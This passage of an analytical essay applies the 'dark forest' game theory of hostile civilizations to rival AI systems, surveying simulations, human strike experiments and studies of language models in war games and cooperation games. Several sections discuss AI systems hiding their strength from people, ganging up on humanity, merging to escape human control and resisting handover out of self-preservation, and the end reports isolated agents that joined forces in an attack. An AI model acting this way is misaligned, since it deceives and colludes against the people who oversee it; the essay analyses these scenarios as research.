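The investor Albert Wenger starts from a similar fear and concludes that several superintelligent systems would be better than one. In *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on his blog Continuations, he argues against a national project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), modeled on the one that built the atomic bomb. He points out that the bomb led to mutual deterrence only because its secrets leaked to the Soviet Union. If there were several superintelligent systems, a bid for domination by one might provoke the others to attack, so each would try to stay inconspicuous, like Liu's civilizations. For an AI system, that would mean not accumulating too many resources.

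Wenger's argument, like Korhonen's, relies on witnesses. If each of ten other systems has a 20% chance of noticing and stopping a bid for domination, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. But if all the systems hide their strength, they will find it harder to tell when one has become too strong. And they might stop each other from seizing power but not care what happens to people. Wenger admits that several systems could gang up on humanity, and he finds his argument only somewhat reassuring.

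The ten systems also have to be different enough to act as rivals. Salib and Goldstein note that a million copies of one system, with identical goals and a way to coordinate, would be a single player. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with varied designs, which would make it harder for them to combine against us.

### How AI systems differ from distant civilizations

Most of the assumptions that make Liu's universe so dangerous look different when the rivals are AI systems on Earth.

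| | Civilizations around different stars | AI systems on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Message and reply | Years to many centuries | Usually under a second |
| Copies | Hard to make, since each needs a new settlement | Easy to make, given enough storage and computers |
| Origins | Probably unrelated | Similar training data, methods and hardware |
| Third parties | Unknown | People who own the computers |
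| Reading a rival's mind | Impossible | Possible in principle, with access to its code |

Fast communication weakens the argument from technological explosion. When a weapon reaches a planet 50 light-years away, the information that prompted the attack is at least a century old. AI systems in regular contact could check on each other every second, so even very rapid progress would be less of a surprise. They could also build a long record of cooperation in a day. However, fast attacks strengthen the motive to strike first, and in this respect AI systems resemble Liu's five warships more than his planets. An interstellar weapon can rarely arrive in time to stop an attack that a rival is about to launch, but a cyberattack might.

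Copies of an AI system make it harder to destroy and may allow it to retaliate. But an attacker can steal a copy and practice attacking it repeatedly. If another system will pursue the same main goal, an AI system also has less reason to avoid being switched off than a civilization has to avoid extinction.

A shared origin gives AI systems a common language, which Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubt we would have with aliens. It may also help the systems predict each other. But systems with similar software may share weaknesses, so an attacker that finds a flaw in its rival may have the same flaw.

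The people who own the computers could act as the enforcer that Liu's universe lacks. They can keep records of what each system does and shut down an attacker. If strikes work 60% of the time, Ou's condition for an enforcer requires people to add at least 36 percentage points to an attacker's risk of destruction. But a system hiding from people cannot ask them for help without revealing itself. People are also a threat to every misaligned system, which gives such systems a reason to cooperate with each other.

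### Promises written in source code

AI systems might also be able to prove what they will do by showing each other their source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, develop an idea from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other before acting. Suppose two AI systems face the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's table, and both submit this program:

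*If the other program is identical to this one, hold fire. Otherwise, attack.*

Both hold fire and get 3,000. If one player submits a different program, the other's program attacks, and the player that switched gets at most 1,000. Neither gains by switching, so peace is an equilibrium even though they play only once and no court protects them. Two programs that always attack are also an equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on the peaceful pair.

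This program is brittle, because a single extra space in the other program's code would start a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a less brittle design by Caspar Oesterheld. With a small probability, say 1%, his program holds fire no matter what. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program would do to it. The 1% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. The chain of simulations stops after 100 steps on average, always on a decision to hold fire, so both programs hold fire. A program that always attacks can exploit the 1% chance, but it gets only 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 1,040 on average, far less than the 3,000 it could have had from peace.

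Real AI systems are much harder to read than a one-line program. Today's leading systems are built on neural networks, which are enormous sets of numbers, and nobody can reliably work out from those numbers everything a network will do. A rival would also need to know that the code it was reading actually controlled the system, that nobody could change it later, and that no hidden copy had other instructions. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2022 that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities, and they present their results as an upper limit on cooperation.

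Showing the code can also be dangerous. In one of their examples, country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory without knowing how strong country 2 is. Suppose a strong country 2 would win a war 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, and each side would lose a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. If country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, it offers only 20%, just enough for a weak country to accept. A strong one expects 60% from fighting, so it refuses and they go to war. The strong country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could then attack.

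DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Country 2 reveals everything only if country 1 has already bound itself to offer a strong country 70% and not to exploit the weak point. Country 2 then gets 70% instead of 60%, and country 1 gets 30% instead of the 20% it could expect from war. An AI system could have the same difficulty if it had to reveal its whole network to prove one fact about itself. If it could prove its strength without revealing the rest, it would not need the condition, so tools for partial disclosure are especially useful.

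### Merging, trading or attacking

Suppose two equally strong AI systems compete for the same computers. A first strike works 60% of the time and destroys a tenth of the computers, and a failed attacker loses everything. Striking first is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the total. No split gives both systems that much, so, as with Fearon's gunslingers, at least one always does better by striking first. If people or other AI systems have a 30% chance of destroying a successful attacker, the value of a first strike falls to about 38%, and both systems do better with an even split.

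The two systems could keep to the split and trade, but similar systems may have little to trade, since each can already do what the other does. Each could also still attack later. A merger could prevent that. The two systems would design a successor that gives equal weight to both their goals, hand over their computers to it, and shut down, so neither could break the deal.

The handover would be risky, because a system that gave up its computers first would be at the other's mercy. The two systems could transfer a few computers at a time, but each would still have to check that the successor had the agreed goals, which brings back the problem of reading a neural network. A system that mainly wanted to preserve itself would probably refuse.

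A successful merger would prevent a war between AI systems but leave people facing a single, stronger system, which is what Wenger wanted to avoid. People could not easily join the merger, because they have no source code that others could read to check their goals or rewrite to bind them to an agreement. They would have to rely on trade, or on keeping enough control over the computers to stop the merger.

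## Computer simulations of rival civilizations

In the small games of the earlier sections, each side chooses once and knows the odds. A simulation can follow rivals that grow, learn and misjudge each other over thousands of steps. Hanson wanted one in 1996 to check his intuition about expansion. Researchers have since built several, though mostly to study when civilizations hide or strike.

### When a weaker rival is catching up

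In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulate two civilizations on a square map. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1 that rises along an S-shaped curve and determines how far it can see and shoot. Each knows where the other is but gets only a noisy reading of its technology level. At each step, a randomly chosen civilization may attack, hide or do nothing. Hiding makes a civilization look less advanced than it is. Attacks land instantly and always destroy a weaker target within range, but never a stronger one. A destroyed civilization gets a payoff of −1 and starts again from nothing.

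Attacking has its own payoff, which Kuusela and Roy vary between −0.2 and 0.1. They treat a negative value mainly as moral reluctance, since they expect the materials for a weapon to lower the payoff very little by comparison. They call a civilization selfish if its payoff for attacking is 0.

The civilizations also differ in how deeply they reason. At level 1, a civilization assumes its rival acts at random. At level 2, it assumes its rival is a level-1 reasoner with goals and beliefs of its own.

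When both civilizations are selfish, about a quarter of all actions are attacks. With a payoff of exactly 0, the stronger side neither gains nor loses anything by attacking a hopelessly weak neighbor, so it attacks on about half of its turns, as it would if it tossed a coin. With a negative payoff, attacks become rare. Kuusela and Roy's conclusion that selfish civilizations always create a warlike universe therefore seems too strong.

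The more interesting experiment starts with a strong civilization and a weak one that may overtake it. It records only what each does first.

| Strong civilization's payoff from attacking | What it assumes about its rival | How often it attacks at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts at random (level 1), or reasons and is selfish too (level 2) | Always |
| −0.1 | Acts at random (level 1) | More often the surer it is that the rival will overtake it |
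| −0.1 | Reasons and is equally reluctant (level 2) | Never |
| −0.1 | Reasons and has a 50% chance of being selfish (level 2) | Up to 23% of the time |

A level-1 civilization has grounds to strike early because a rival that acts at random might attack for no reason once it is ahead. A level-2 civilization does not strike, because it sees that a reluctant rival would gain nothing by attacking a civilization that can no longer threaten it. Deeper reasoning therefore prevents the attack in this case, although the paper's title suggests the opposite. When the rival's motives are in doubt, the attack happens after all.

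The 23% estimate has a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points, so on its own it could be a fluke. But all four estimates for strong civilizations that are at least 75% sure of losing their lead lie between 14% and 23%, and the estimates are zero for those that think losing it is unlikely. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The estimates also count a civilization as peaceful if it plans to wait and attack just before its rival catches up, so the chance that a strong civilization ever attacks could be higher.

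Doubt also makes the weak civilization hide more often. It hides at most 8% of the time when both sides know that the other is reluctant, but between 31% and 50% of the time when each thinks the other may be selfish.

These rules favor the attacker because a strike on a weaker rival cannot fail, nobody else is watching, and no time passes between seeing a target and hitting it. Kuusela and Roy also admit that real civilizations would not know where everyone is. Dam's theorem about unseen players addresses that situation.

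### Striking as an inherited habit

Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* includes two simulations in which civilizations first have to find each other. In the selection model, 100 civilizations have fixed positions on a map whose opposite edges join. Each civilization inherits whether it broadcasts and whether it strikes everyone it finds. A fixed share is hostile and always strikes. Light and weapons take time to travel, and a civilization that hides is much harder to find. If a strike fails, the target learns who attacked it and strikes back. Any strike may also expose the attacker to everyone else.

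Whenever a civilization dies, a survivor's offspring takes its place and copies the parent's habits, with a 2% chance of a mutation. Civilizations with more peaceful contacts have more offspring, so broadcasting has an advantage as well as a danger. Ou ran each setting 12 times, with 3,000 steps per run.

By default, 10% of civilizations are hostile and strikes succeed 70% of the time. The share of civilizations that broadcast falls from 70% to 5% or less in every run. Striking falls to 2% or less, even though war is risk-dominant at these values under Ou's two-player formula.

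The formula assumes that both sides have located each other, but in the simulation a civilization that finds a neighbor has usually not been noticed. A strike still carries the 21% risk of extinction from the two-player example. Waiting while peaceful civilizations hold fire carries the example's full 7% risk only if the neighbor is certain to find the civilization later. If the neighbor has a one-in-five chance of finding it, the risk is 1.4%. Most strikes therefore kill a neighbor that was not yet a danger, and expose the striker to a much higher risk of extinction than waiting would.

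Striking persists in what Ou calls a hunting ground, where 30% of civilizations are hostile, strikes succeed 95% of the time, and no third party can see a strike. The risk of a deadly reply to a strike is only 4.75% there, so striking is safer when the neighbor has more than about a one-in-six chance of finding the striker. Between 15% and 85% of the non-hostile civilizations end up as strikers in 11 of the 12 runs, and more than half do in four runs.

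Most civilizations keep broadcasting when none are hostile and contact brings a large enough advantage. So even the spread of silence, the more robust of the two results, depends on some civilizations being hostile.

The selection model resembles Kent's idea that predators leave mostly quiet survivors, but it also assumes that newcomers copy the survivors' habits. This assumption fits colonies fairly well, though a species that evolves on its own planet has nobody to copy. If every new species started out noisy, the habit of silence could not build up in the same way.

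### Strong civilizations that remove small ones

In the reasoning model, civilizations arise independently and make their own decisions. Each new civilization appears at a random time in unoccupied territory, so the finite map limits how many there can be. It starts small and grows on resources that it shares with overlapping neighbors. Its capability occasionally jumps fivefold, which is Ou's version of the technological explosion. Larger civilizations are easier to find, and their strikes succeed more often against smaller targets.

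Each civilization watches the others it has found but not attacked, and uses the share of them that somebody destroys to estimate the danger. It starts by assuming a share of only 0.5%. It then applies Ou's formulas for hiding and striking, adjusted for unequal strength and for cases where only one side has found the other.

Among civilizations that have lived for at least 100 steps, a median of 10% broadcast. Those that hide have typically come to believe a civilization has a 13% chance of being destroyed once somebody finds it. If Ou stops them from learning, all of them broadcast.

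Non-hostile civilizations strike 68% of those they find that are at least five times smaller, and 60% of those two to five times smaller. They strike only 1% of their peers and no larger civilizations. Overall, they strike a median of 36% of those they find. Because newcomers arrive broadcasting, a median of only 13% live for 100 steps. Most die before they find anyone.

Removing the hostile civilizations barely changes this, with the median then at 37%. A strike on a much smaller neighbor almost never fails, so the threshold for striking is roughly the cost of the strike divided by the loss from extinction. Ou sets that ratio at 0.0005. A newcomer's initial estimate of the danger is 0.005, ten times the threshold, so even a civilization that has never seen a strike is afraid enough to launch one. Others see the result and become more afraid. At a ratio of 0.05, the threshold is ten times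 the initial estimate, and striking nearly stops, with a median of 1%.

Such a high cost has no obvious source. If a civilization values its future at a million years of its present output, a ratio of 0.0005 is 500 years of output, and 0.05 is 50,000 years. Building and launching a weapon would almost certainly take less than either. If anything restrains a strong civilization in this model, it is more likely to be moral reluctance, as in Kuusela and Roy's simulation, or the danger that others will see the attack.

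### Why Ou's models disagree about striking

In both models, striking an equal is a poor strategy because an equal can hit back if the attack fails. Strikers die out in the selection model, where a strike is as likely to succeed against one civilization as another, and civilizations in the reasoning model almost never strike their peers.

Unlike the selection model, the reasoning model includes targets that cannot hit back effectively and lets civilizations choose which targets to strike. A striker in the selection model attacks everyone it finds, including those it would do better to leave alone. If that model had included weak targets, a habit of striking only them might have survived.

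When Ou keeps all capabilities fixed and equal in the reasoning model, no civilization strikes first, 87% of newcomers survive for 100 steps, and about 160 civilizations are alive at a time instead of about 20. Nearly all of them still hide. This run removes both growth and inequality, so it can't show which matters more. In other runs, removing the sudden jumps lowers the median from 36% to 18%, so the jumps account for about half of the strikes.

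In the reasoning model, civilizations mostly attack preventively, striking small civilizations that might become dangerous. This is much closer to the behavior of Liu's hunters than to two equals attacking out of mutual fear. But unlike Liu's hunters, who fire at whoever they find, these attackers spare any civilization nearly as strong as they are.

### Language models playing aliens

In *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*, Mingyu Jin and colleagues used language models instead of formulas to make the decisions. Each simulated civilization has a pacifist, militarist or isolationist worldview and five resources, including military strength and technology. In each round, it decides how to develop and can offer friendship or cooperation, refuse cooperation, or launch a war of annihilation. A second program checks that its decisions fit its worldview. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4,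 both long out of date.

Jin and colleagues programmed militarists to attack any weaker civilization they identified, so the simulation's support for Hawking's warning was built in. The isolationists' behavior is more informative. They watched others for a while, then offered to cooperate with those that seemed harmless.

Jin and colleagues also compared instant communication with messages that take several rounds to arrive. When communication was instant, militarists went to war at once. When it was delayed, they still attacked less developed civilizations directly, but armed themselves first when facing an equal or stronger one, which gave their targets time to arm or find allies. Delay therefore made aggressors more careful in the simulation, whereas Liu argues that it is a reason to hurry.

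Delay changed 62% of public actions by GPT-4's militarists and 21% of those by its pacifists. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 37% and 9%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

Another problem with using language models for this is that the model may have been reproducing the plots of science fiction. The civilizations had names from the genre, such as the Klingons, the Borg and "Three Body". In one published example, the agent for Three Body wrote that it was arming to survive in "this dark forest universe". The model's training data evidently included the novel, or at least its central idea.

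### When a hunter should risk a look

Most of the simulations above treat observation as safe. In *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025), La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues study a game in which looking for a target reveals the observer. A pursuer tries to catch an evader on a flat map before time runs out. The pursuer can ask for the evader's position at any moment, but the evader then learns the pursuer's position too and shoots at it. The shot has a 50% chance of killing the pursuer at a set distance, called the shooting radius, and a 25% chance at twice that distance.

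Both sides learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and repeats those that earn rewards. After 20,000 practice games, La Gatta and colleagues tested the pursuer on 500 more and compared it with pursuers that followed fixed rules.

| When the pursuer looks | Catches the evader | Dies | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| Every 5 steps | 18% | 82% | 0% |
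| Every 20 steps | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| Every 40 steps | 58% | 42% | 1% |
| Every 50 steps | 28% | 27% | 45% |
| When it has learned to | 62% | 35% | 3% |

Looking constantly is no more successful than never looking, and it is far more deadly. The trained pursuer keeps an estimate of where the evader is and tends to look when that estimate becomes unreliable. During training, it first learned to stay quiet, then learned over thousands of games when breaking its silence was worthwhile. When La Gatta and colleagues increased the shooting radius, the pursuer looked and won less often.

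This supports a more flexible policy than Yu's advice to stop observing others, but only for a pursuer that has something to gain. A pursuer that never looks for the evader always survives, because the evader cannot find it. If it valued survival most, as Liu's first axiom requires, it would stay silent and let the evader go. A civilization would have reason to risk looking if its neighbor might otherwise find and attack it, but the game leaves out that possibility.

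### What moves the results

The table compares the effects of four conditions. Where a simulation keeps a condition fixed, its results cannot show what that condition does.

| Simulation | Delay | Visibility | Inequality | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuusela and Roy | None | No third parties | Only the stronger side can destroy the other | Fear of losing the lead can cause a strike |
| Ou, selection | Always present | Striking survives in a setting where third parties can't see it | None | None |
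| Ou, reasoning | Always present | Strikes fall from 36% to 14% when each has a 60% chance of exposing the attacker | 68% of much smaller civilizations struck, 1% of peers | No strikes when capabilities are fixed and equal |
| *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* | Militarists arm before attacking equals | Not tested | Militarists attack the weak by design | A peaceful target falls further behind while militarists arm |
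| La Gatta and colleagues | Information gets old between looks | Looking reveals the pursuer, who wins less as shots become deadlier | Relative speed has no clear effect on wins | None |

Delay is the least understood of the four, although Liu's argument depends heavily on it. Both of Ou's models include it, but his published runs don't compare them with a version in which light arrives instantly. Only the simulations with language models included both conditions.

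### Settings that nobody has measured

Ou says that his simulations illustrate the theory and are not evidence about the universe. He chose the initial belief that almost nobody strikes, the age at which a civilization counts as established, and the cost of a strike. Changing that cost a hundredfold turns a galaxy where the strong regularly destroy the weak into one where they almost never do, and we have no observations that show which value is closer to the truth.

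Running the simulation a thousand times would not make the chosen cost any more realistic. It would reduce the uncertainty about how often an outcome occurs, since something that happens in all 12 runs could still fail to happen in up to about 22% of a longer series.

A simulation with invented settings can still refute a claim that something *must* happen. In Ou's selection model, striking dies out even with hostile civilizations, slow communication and fairly reliable weapons. Anyone who says those conditions force civilizations to destroy whoever they find has to explain what the model is missing. The reasoning model is an equally good counterexample to the claim that a galaxy without hostile civilizations must be safe.

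A simulation can also show which unknowns deserve attention. In the reasoning model, a typical civilization's hostility matters less than its ability to destroy a weaker neighbor with few resources and without being seen. Physicists can at least estimate how much energy an interstellar weapon needs and how far away others could see it, but nobody can estimate how many aliens are malicious.

None of these simulations lets a civilization choose to spread to other stars as fast as it can, so they don't test Hanson's suspicion that rapid expansion beats both hiding and striking. He asked for a simulation to check it almost thirty years ago.

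## Experiments with people and with language models

Simulated civilizations strike according to their rules, but experiments with people can test the claim behind the Hobbesian trap, that fear alone can make someone attack.

### Paying to disarm a stranger

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, tested this claim with a game for two strangers at separate computers. Each starts with 1,500 yen and may press a button within one minute. If neither presses it, both keep all their money. If someone does, the first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. Pressing never earns money, so the only financial reason to press is to prevent the other player from doing so first.

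*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a replication by the same three researchers, reports that half of the 32 players pressed. In another version, only one of the two players could press, so that player had nothing to fear, and only 1 of 26 pressed. With so few players, the true rate in that version could be as high as 20%, but the difference is still too large to attribute to chance.

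Simunovic and colleagues concluded that people press out of fear rather than spite. One could object that the second version also makes the target helpless, which takes away a spiteful player's excuse of self-defense. The replication helps answer this objection because the researchers asked all 176 players how satisfied they would be with each outcome. Only five preferred a successful strike to mutual restraint. All five pressed, but so did 29 others, 17 of whom said they would have been happier with restraint.

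Boehm, Rusch and Guererk (2016), in *What makes people go to war?*, found a similar pattern in conflicts between groups. People attacked both pre-emptively and in retaliation because they wanted to protect their own group, and removing the threat from the other group led to full peace.

The button game separates fear from spite, but it cannot measure the effect of greed because players cannot take anything from each other. Players also cannot hide, so the game tests only the half of the dark forest argument about striking.

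### How a small threat grows

The version with one working button gives a rough estimate of the base threat among students. One in 26 is about 4%, which is too low to justify pressing.

If both players are equally fast and the other tries to press with probability *r*, holding back loses 1,000*r* yen on average. Pressing loses 100 yen if it succeeds and 1,000 yen if the other player is faster, which averages 100 + 450*r* yen. Pressing is therefore better only when *r* is above 18%.

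*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) and the 2017 replication used other amounts in the game, but pressing always cost 100 yen.

| Game | Starting money | Loss if struck | Pressing is better when *r* is above | Players who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first study | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | 50% |
| Simunovic and colleagues, second study | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | 30% |
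| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500 yen | 400 yen | 40% | About 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the 2013 studies, so many players pressed that pressing was the better choice. Almost none of them were spiteful, so most of the danger came from players' fear of each other, much as Schelling described. But even in the study with the most nervous players, half did not press, so the chain of suspicion was far from making an attack certain.

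In the 2017 replication, where 19% of players pressed the button, a player who struck out of fear could expect to lose about 139 yen, while one who held back could expect to lose about 97. Like the stag hunt, the game has two equilibria. One is peaceful and the other warlike, and different groups of students have ended up nearer to one or the other.

The researchers suspect that fewer people pressed in the replication because an attack did less damage. That may be part of the reason, but the rate had already fallen from 50% to 30% between two studies with the same stakes. In the replication, 30% of men and 5% of women pressed. Nobody had predicted this difference, and the earlier studies did not clearly show it. The exact strike rates are therefore a poor guide to what people would do in other settings.

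The sums are also tiny, since 1,000 yen was worth about US$9. If every amount were a million times larger, the threshold in the first game would still be 18%, for much the same reason that the loss from extinction mostly cancels out of Ou's formula. But a student who loses still goes home with the rest of the money, and nobody knows whether people whose survival was at risk would think more carefully or panic.

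### Groups, nationalities and hope

Civilizations and states are groups, and groups may behave differently from individuals. Mifune and colleagues let teams of three students talk for five minutes before deciding together. The researchers expected people to press more often against a team than against an individual, because people tend to think groups are more aggressive.

Teams facing a single person pressed most often. Their rate was about twice that of single players facing each other, and the paper's test statistics imply that it was 72%, against 34% for the single people they faced. Teams may have pressed more because they had more to lose in total, since an attack took 400 yen from each member. They may also have thought a lone opponent would be frightened enough to strike first.

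If the second explanation is right, the teams feared that their opponents were afraid, when their opponents mostly were not. Pressing is the better choice in this game only when the danger exceeds 40%, so it was slightly the worse choice for the teams. Most of the lone players made the opposite mistake and held back when they faced a 72% danger.

Arbitrary groups made little difference to how often players struck. The 2017 replication sorted players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky, and 19.3% pressed the button whether or not the opponent shared their taste. Nationality did make a difference in *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, in which Gries had American, Chinese and Japanese students play each other. The Chinese and Japanese students struck each other and the Americans more often than they struck their compatriots.

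Gries then showed 127 American adults real CNN interviews about economic ties with China. Those who saw the ties presented favorably struck Chinese players less often, and those who saw them presented unfavorably struck more often. If a television interview can change how often people strike, the wording of the instructions probably can too. In the 2017 replication, the researchers deliberately avoided words such as "attack" and "defense," so a game introduced as a war might have produced different results.

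Pre-emptive strikes may also have more to do with a lack of hope than with fear. Nir Halevy, a professor at Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that people who had just recalled a hopeful experience struck less often than those who had recalled a frightening or a happy one, according to the school. Fear had no consistent effect across his five studies. The evidence is mixed, though, as Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, found that players who saw a potential threat felt more fear and more hope, and were more likely to strike.

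This matters less to the Hobbesian trap than it might seem, because the trap requires only an expectation that the other side may strike, even if nobody feels frightened. Hope presumably works by lowering that expectation.

### Weapons that the other side can see

The button game ends within a minute, too quickly for players to build trust. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round one could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost all its earnings, earned much less afterwards and could not strike back. Up to 80% of players struck. The experiment found a strong fear of nastiness but no pure nastiness, and mutual trust could make players considerably less hostile.

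*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added weapons to this game. Players could buy one weapon per round for 1 Australian dollar, and striking cost AU$1.50. A striker with more weapons destroyed the other player and stayed safe. If both had the same number, a strike destroyed them both, and a striker with fewer weapons destroyed only themselves.

| Version | Pairs | Pairs in which somebody struck |
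|---|---|---|
| Equal start, weapons visible | 29 | 45% |
| Equal start, weapons hidden | 29 | 10% |
| One player starts half a weapon ahead, weapons visible | 30 | 70% |
| The same, with trade | 26 | 27% |

Guaranteed retaliation deterred every strike when players could see that it would come. In the visible version with an equal start, nobody struck while the two sides were level. In 17 pairs one player got ahead, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them immediately.

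When weapons were hidden, one player in each of 16 pairs got ahead without knowing it, and all 16 pairs stayed at peace. The only three strikes in this version each destroyed both players, and one was a mistake. A player who thinks it is equally likely to be ahead, level or behind has a two-thirds chance of destroying itself by striking, which is a good reason to wait. Hidden weapons made bargaining harder in Fearon's model, but here the players had nothing to bargain over. The result supports hiding one's strength, at least from a rival that would be harmed by a failed strike.

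The pairs that started unequal behaved contrary to Ou's reasoning model, in which civilizations attack much smaller neighbors and spare near equals. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the players were only half a weapon apart. Nine of those 15 came in the first round, before a larger gap was possible. Even so, seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace had a gap of at least one and a half weapons.

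Nobody could buy more than one weapon per round, so a leader with that margin could safely wait and watch. Jervis made the same point about Britain on its island. Ou's small civilizations, by contrast, can suddenly become five times as capable. The experiment had no such technological explosions, which may be why the strong felt safe enough to leave the weak alone.

In the version with trade, the two players could also divide AU$7 each round if they agreed how to split it, but a strike permanently ended this option. Players who kept the peace almost always agreed, usually on equal shares. Trade cut the strike rate from 70% to 27% but did not reduce spending on weapons. This somewhat supports Salib and Goldstein's hope that trade could keep AI systems and people at peace, although the players in this experiment were equally good at earning money and neither could get a share of the AU$7 without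 the other's agreement.

### When one side is about to grow stronger

In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink, Dong and Huang removed the fear of being attacked. Only the declining player can start a war in their game, so any war must be preventive.

The game has two stages, each with 10 tokens to divide. In each stage, the rising player offers a share, and the declining player either accepts it or fights for all 20 tokens. A war costs each player 5 tokens. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning a war in the first stage but only a 30% chance in the second.

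Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage, and it can break any promise about the second. Purely selfish players should therefore always go to war. The table shows how often declining players fought in the first stage and what happened when Abbink and colleagues changed one condition at a time.

| Version | Prediction for selfish players | Fought in the first stage |
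|---|---|---|
| Basic game | War | 57% |
| Declining player wins 70% of early wars | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player can bind itself | Peace | 44% |
| Two minutes of chat beforehand | War | 29% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | War | 37% |
| War costs each player 9 tokens | Peace | 27% |
| War costs each player 1 token | War | 72% |

Declining players faced a real commitment problem, because rising players who reached the second stage of the basic game offered their weakened partners about half a token out of 10. Yet 43% of declining players kept the peace in the first stage, and many fought in versions where a peaceful bargain was available.

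The small stakes partly explain why people departed so far from the theory. A token was worth about 3 US cents, so a declining player who accepted 10 tokens instead of fighting for an average of 11 gave up about 3 cents on average and avoided a gamble. When Abbink and colleagues raised the cost of war to 9 tokens, which made fighting clearly unattractive, war nearly disappeared in the later rounds. They point out that this implies more destructive weapons could make preventive war less likely.

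Letting the players chat helped more than letting the rising player bind itself, even though nothing said in the chat was binding. In the basic game, rising players could announce a plan for the second stage, but declining players ignored it. Pairs that chatted often settled on an even split in both stages, and declining players rejected an offer of 5 tokens only 31% of the time, compared with 66% without chat.

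Ou's second condition, that no message changes the receiver's estimate of whether the sender is hostile, therefore looks wrong for people who share a language and a sense of fairness, but it may still hold for aliens. If Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis are right that signals between stars would not amount to communication, two alien civilizations would be more like the players who could not chat.

The 2017 replication suggests that a country might make itself safer by disarming, and mentions Japan's dispute over the article of its constitution that limits its use of military force. Almost nobody in the replication's button game struck a player who could not strike back. But a helpless opponent in that game had nothing worth taking. In the second stage of the preventive game there was something to take, and strong players took nearly all of it.

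### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can put language models in such situations far more cheaply than people, and several have given models simulated nuclear weapons. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight imaginary countries, and all five models they tested tended to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had pairs of more recent models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises, with options from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

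At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to back down. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

These results are alarming for anyone who wants to let language models advise on a nuclear crisis, but they are less informative about the dark forest argument. Both sides were armed in every game, and without a version in which only one side could strike, like the one Simunovic and colleagues used, nobody can tell whether the models escalated because they feared an attack or because they were trying to win. The games also begin in a crisis, so they cannot show how often two peaceful rivals would enter one.

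The models may also be imitating their training data, which was a problem with the language models that played alien civilizations too. Payne finds support in the games for ideas from Schelling and Jervis, but the training data presumably includes both writers' work, along with many novels and films in which nuclear crises go badly. A model also has nothing at stake in a simulated war, unless it somehow cares about the part it is playing.

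### How models treat each other

Much simpler games let researchers vary one condition at a time. Za, Panos and Cuhel did this for MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, and analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models.

Za and colleagues found that some models that appeared to favor copies of themselves were responding to correlation, meaning how closely they expected the other player's choices to match their own. These models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy.

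Salib and Goldstein's payoffs illustrate how this can work. Each side gets 3,000 if both keep the peace and 1,000 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If *m* is the chance that the other side makes the same choice, a player can expect 3,000*m* from holding back and 1,000*m* + 5,000(1 − *m*) from attacking. Holding back is better when *m* is above about 71%, even though this is a prisoner's dilemma. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

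AI systems that reason this way could stay at peace even if they had different goals and developers, as long as they expected to think alike. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs had to read each other's code to do this. People would benefit less, because an AI system has less reason to expect a person's choices to match its own.

However, the instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different families among the seven models, and the families differed markedly in how readily they forgave or exploited a partner. A single word in the instructions can therefore change whether AI systems cooperate, and an average over several models may not describe any of them.

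After observing a model in only 5 to 10 scenarios, Za and colleagues could still predict about half of the variation in its behavior in new ones. An AI system that could study a rival this way would be less uncertain about it than the chain of suspicion assumes. But a rival hiding its aims could behave well in the scenarios it was observed in, and leaving half of the variation unexplained is risky when one mistake could be fatal.

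AI agents have also cooperated without any researcher asking them to. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from each other had joined forces in an attack that July. A. Nobody's silent war depends on the assumption that AI systems which discover each other will see a threat, but these agents worked together. However, they all came from one developer and may have had nothing to fight over, so they are weak evidence about how rivals with conflicting goals would behave. The incident isn't reassuring for people either, because the agents cooperated to attack somebody else.

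## What the history of war shows about striking first

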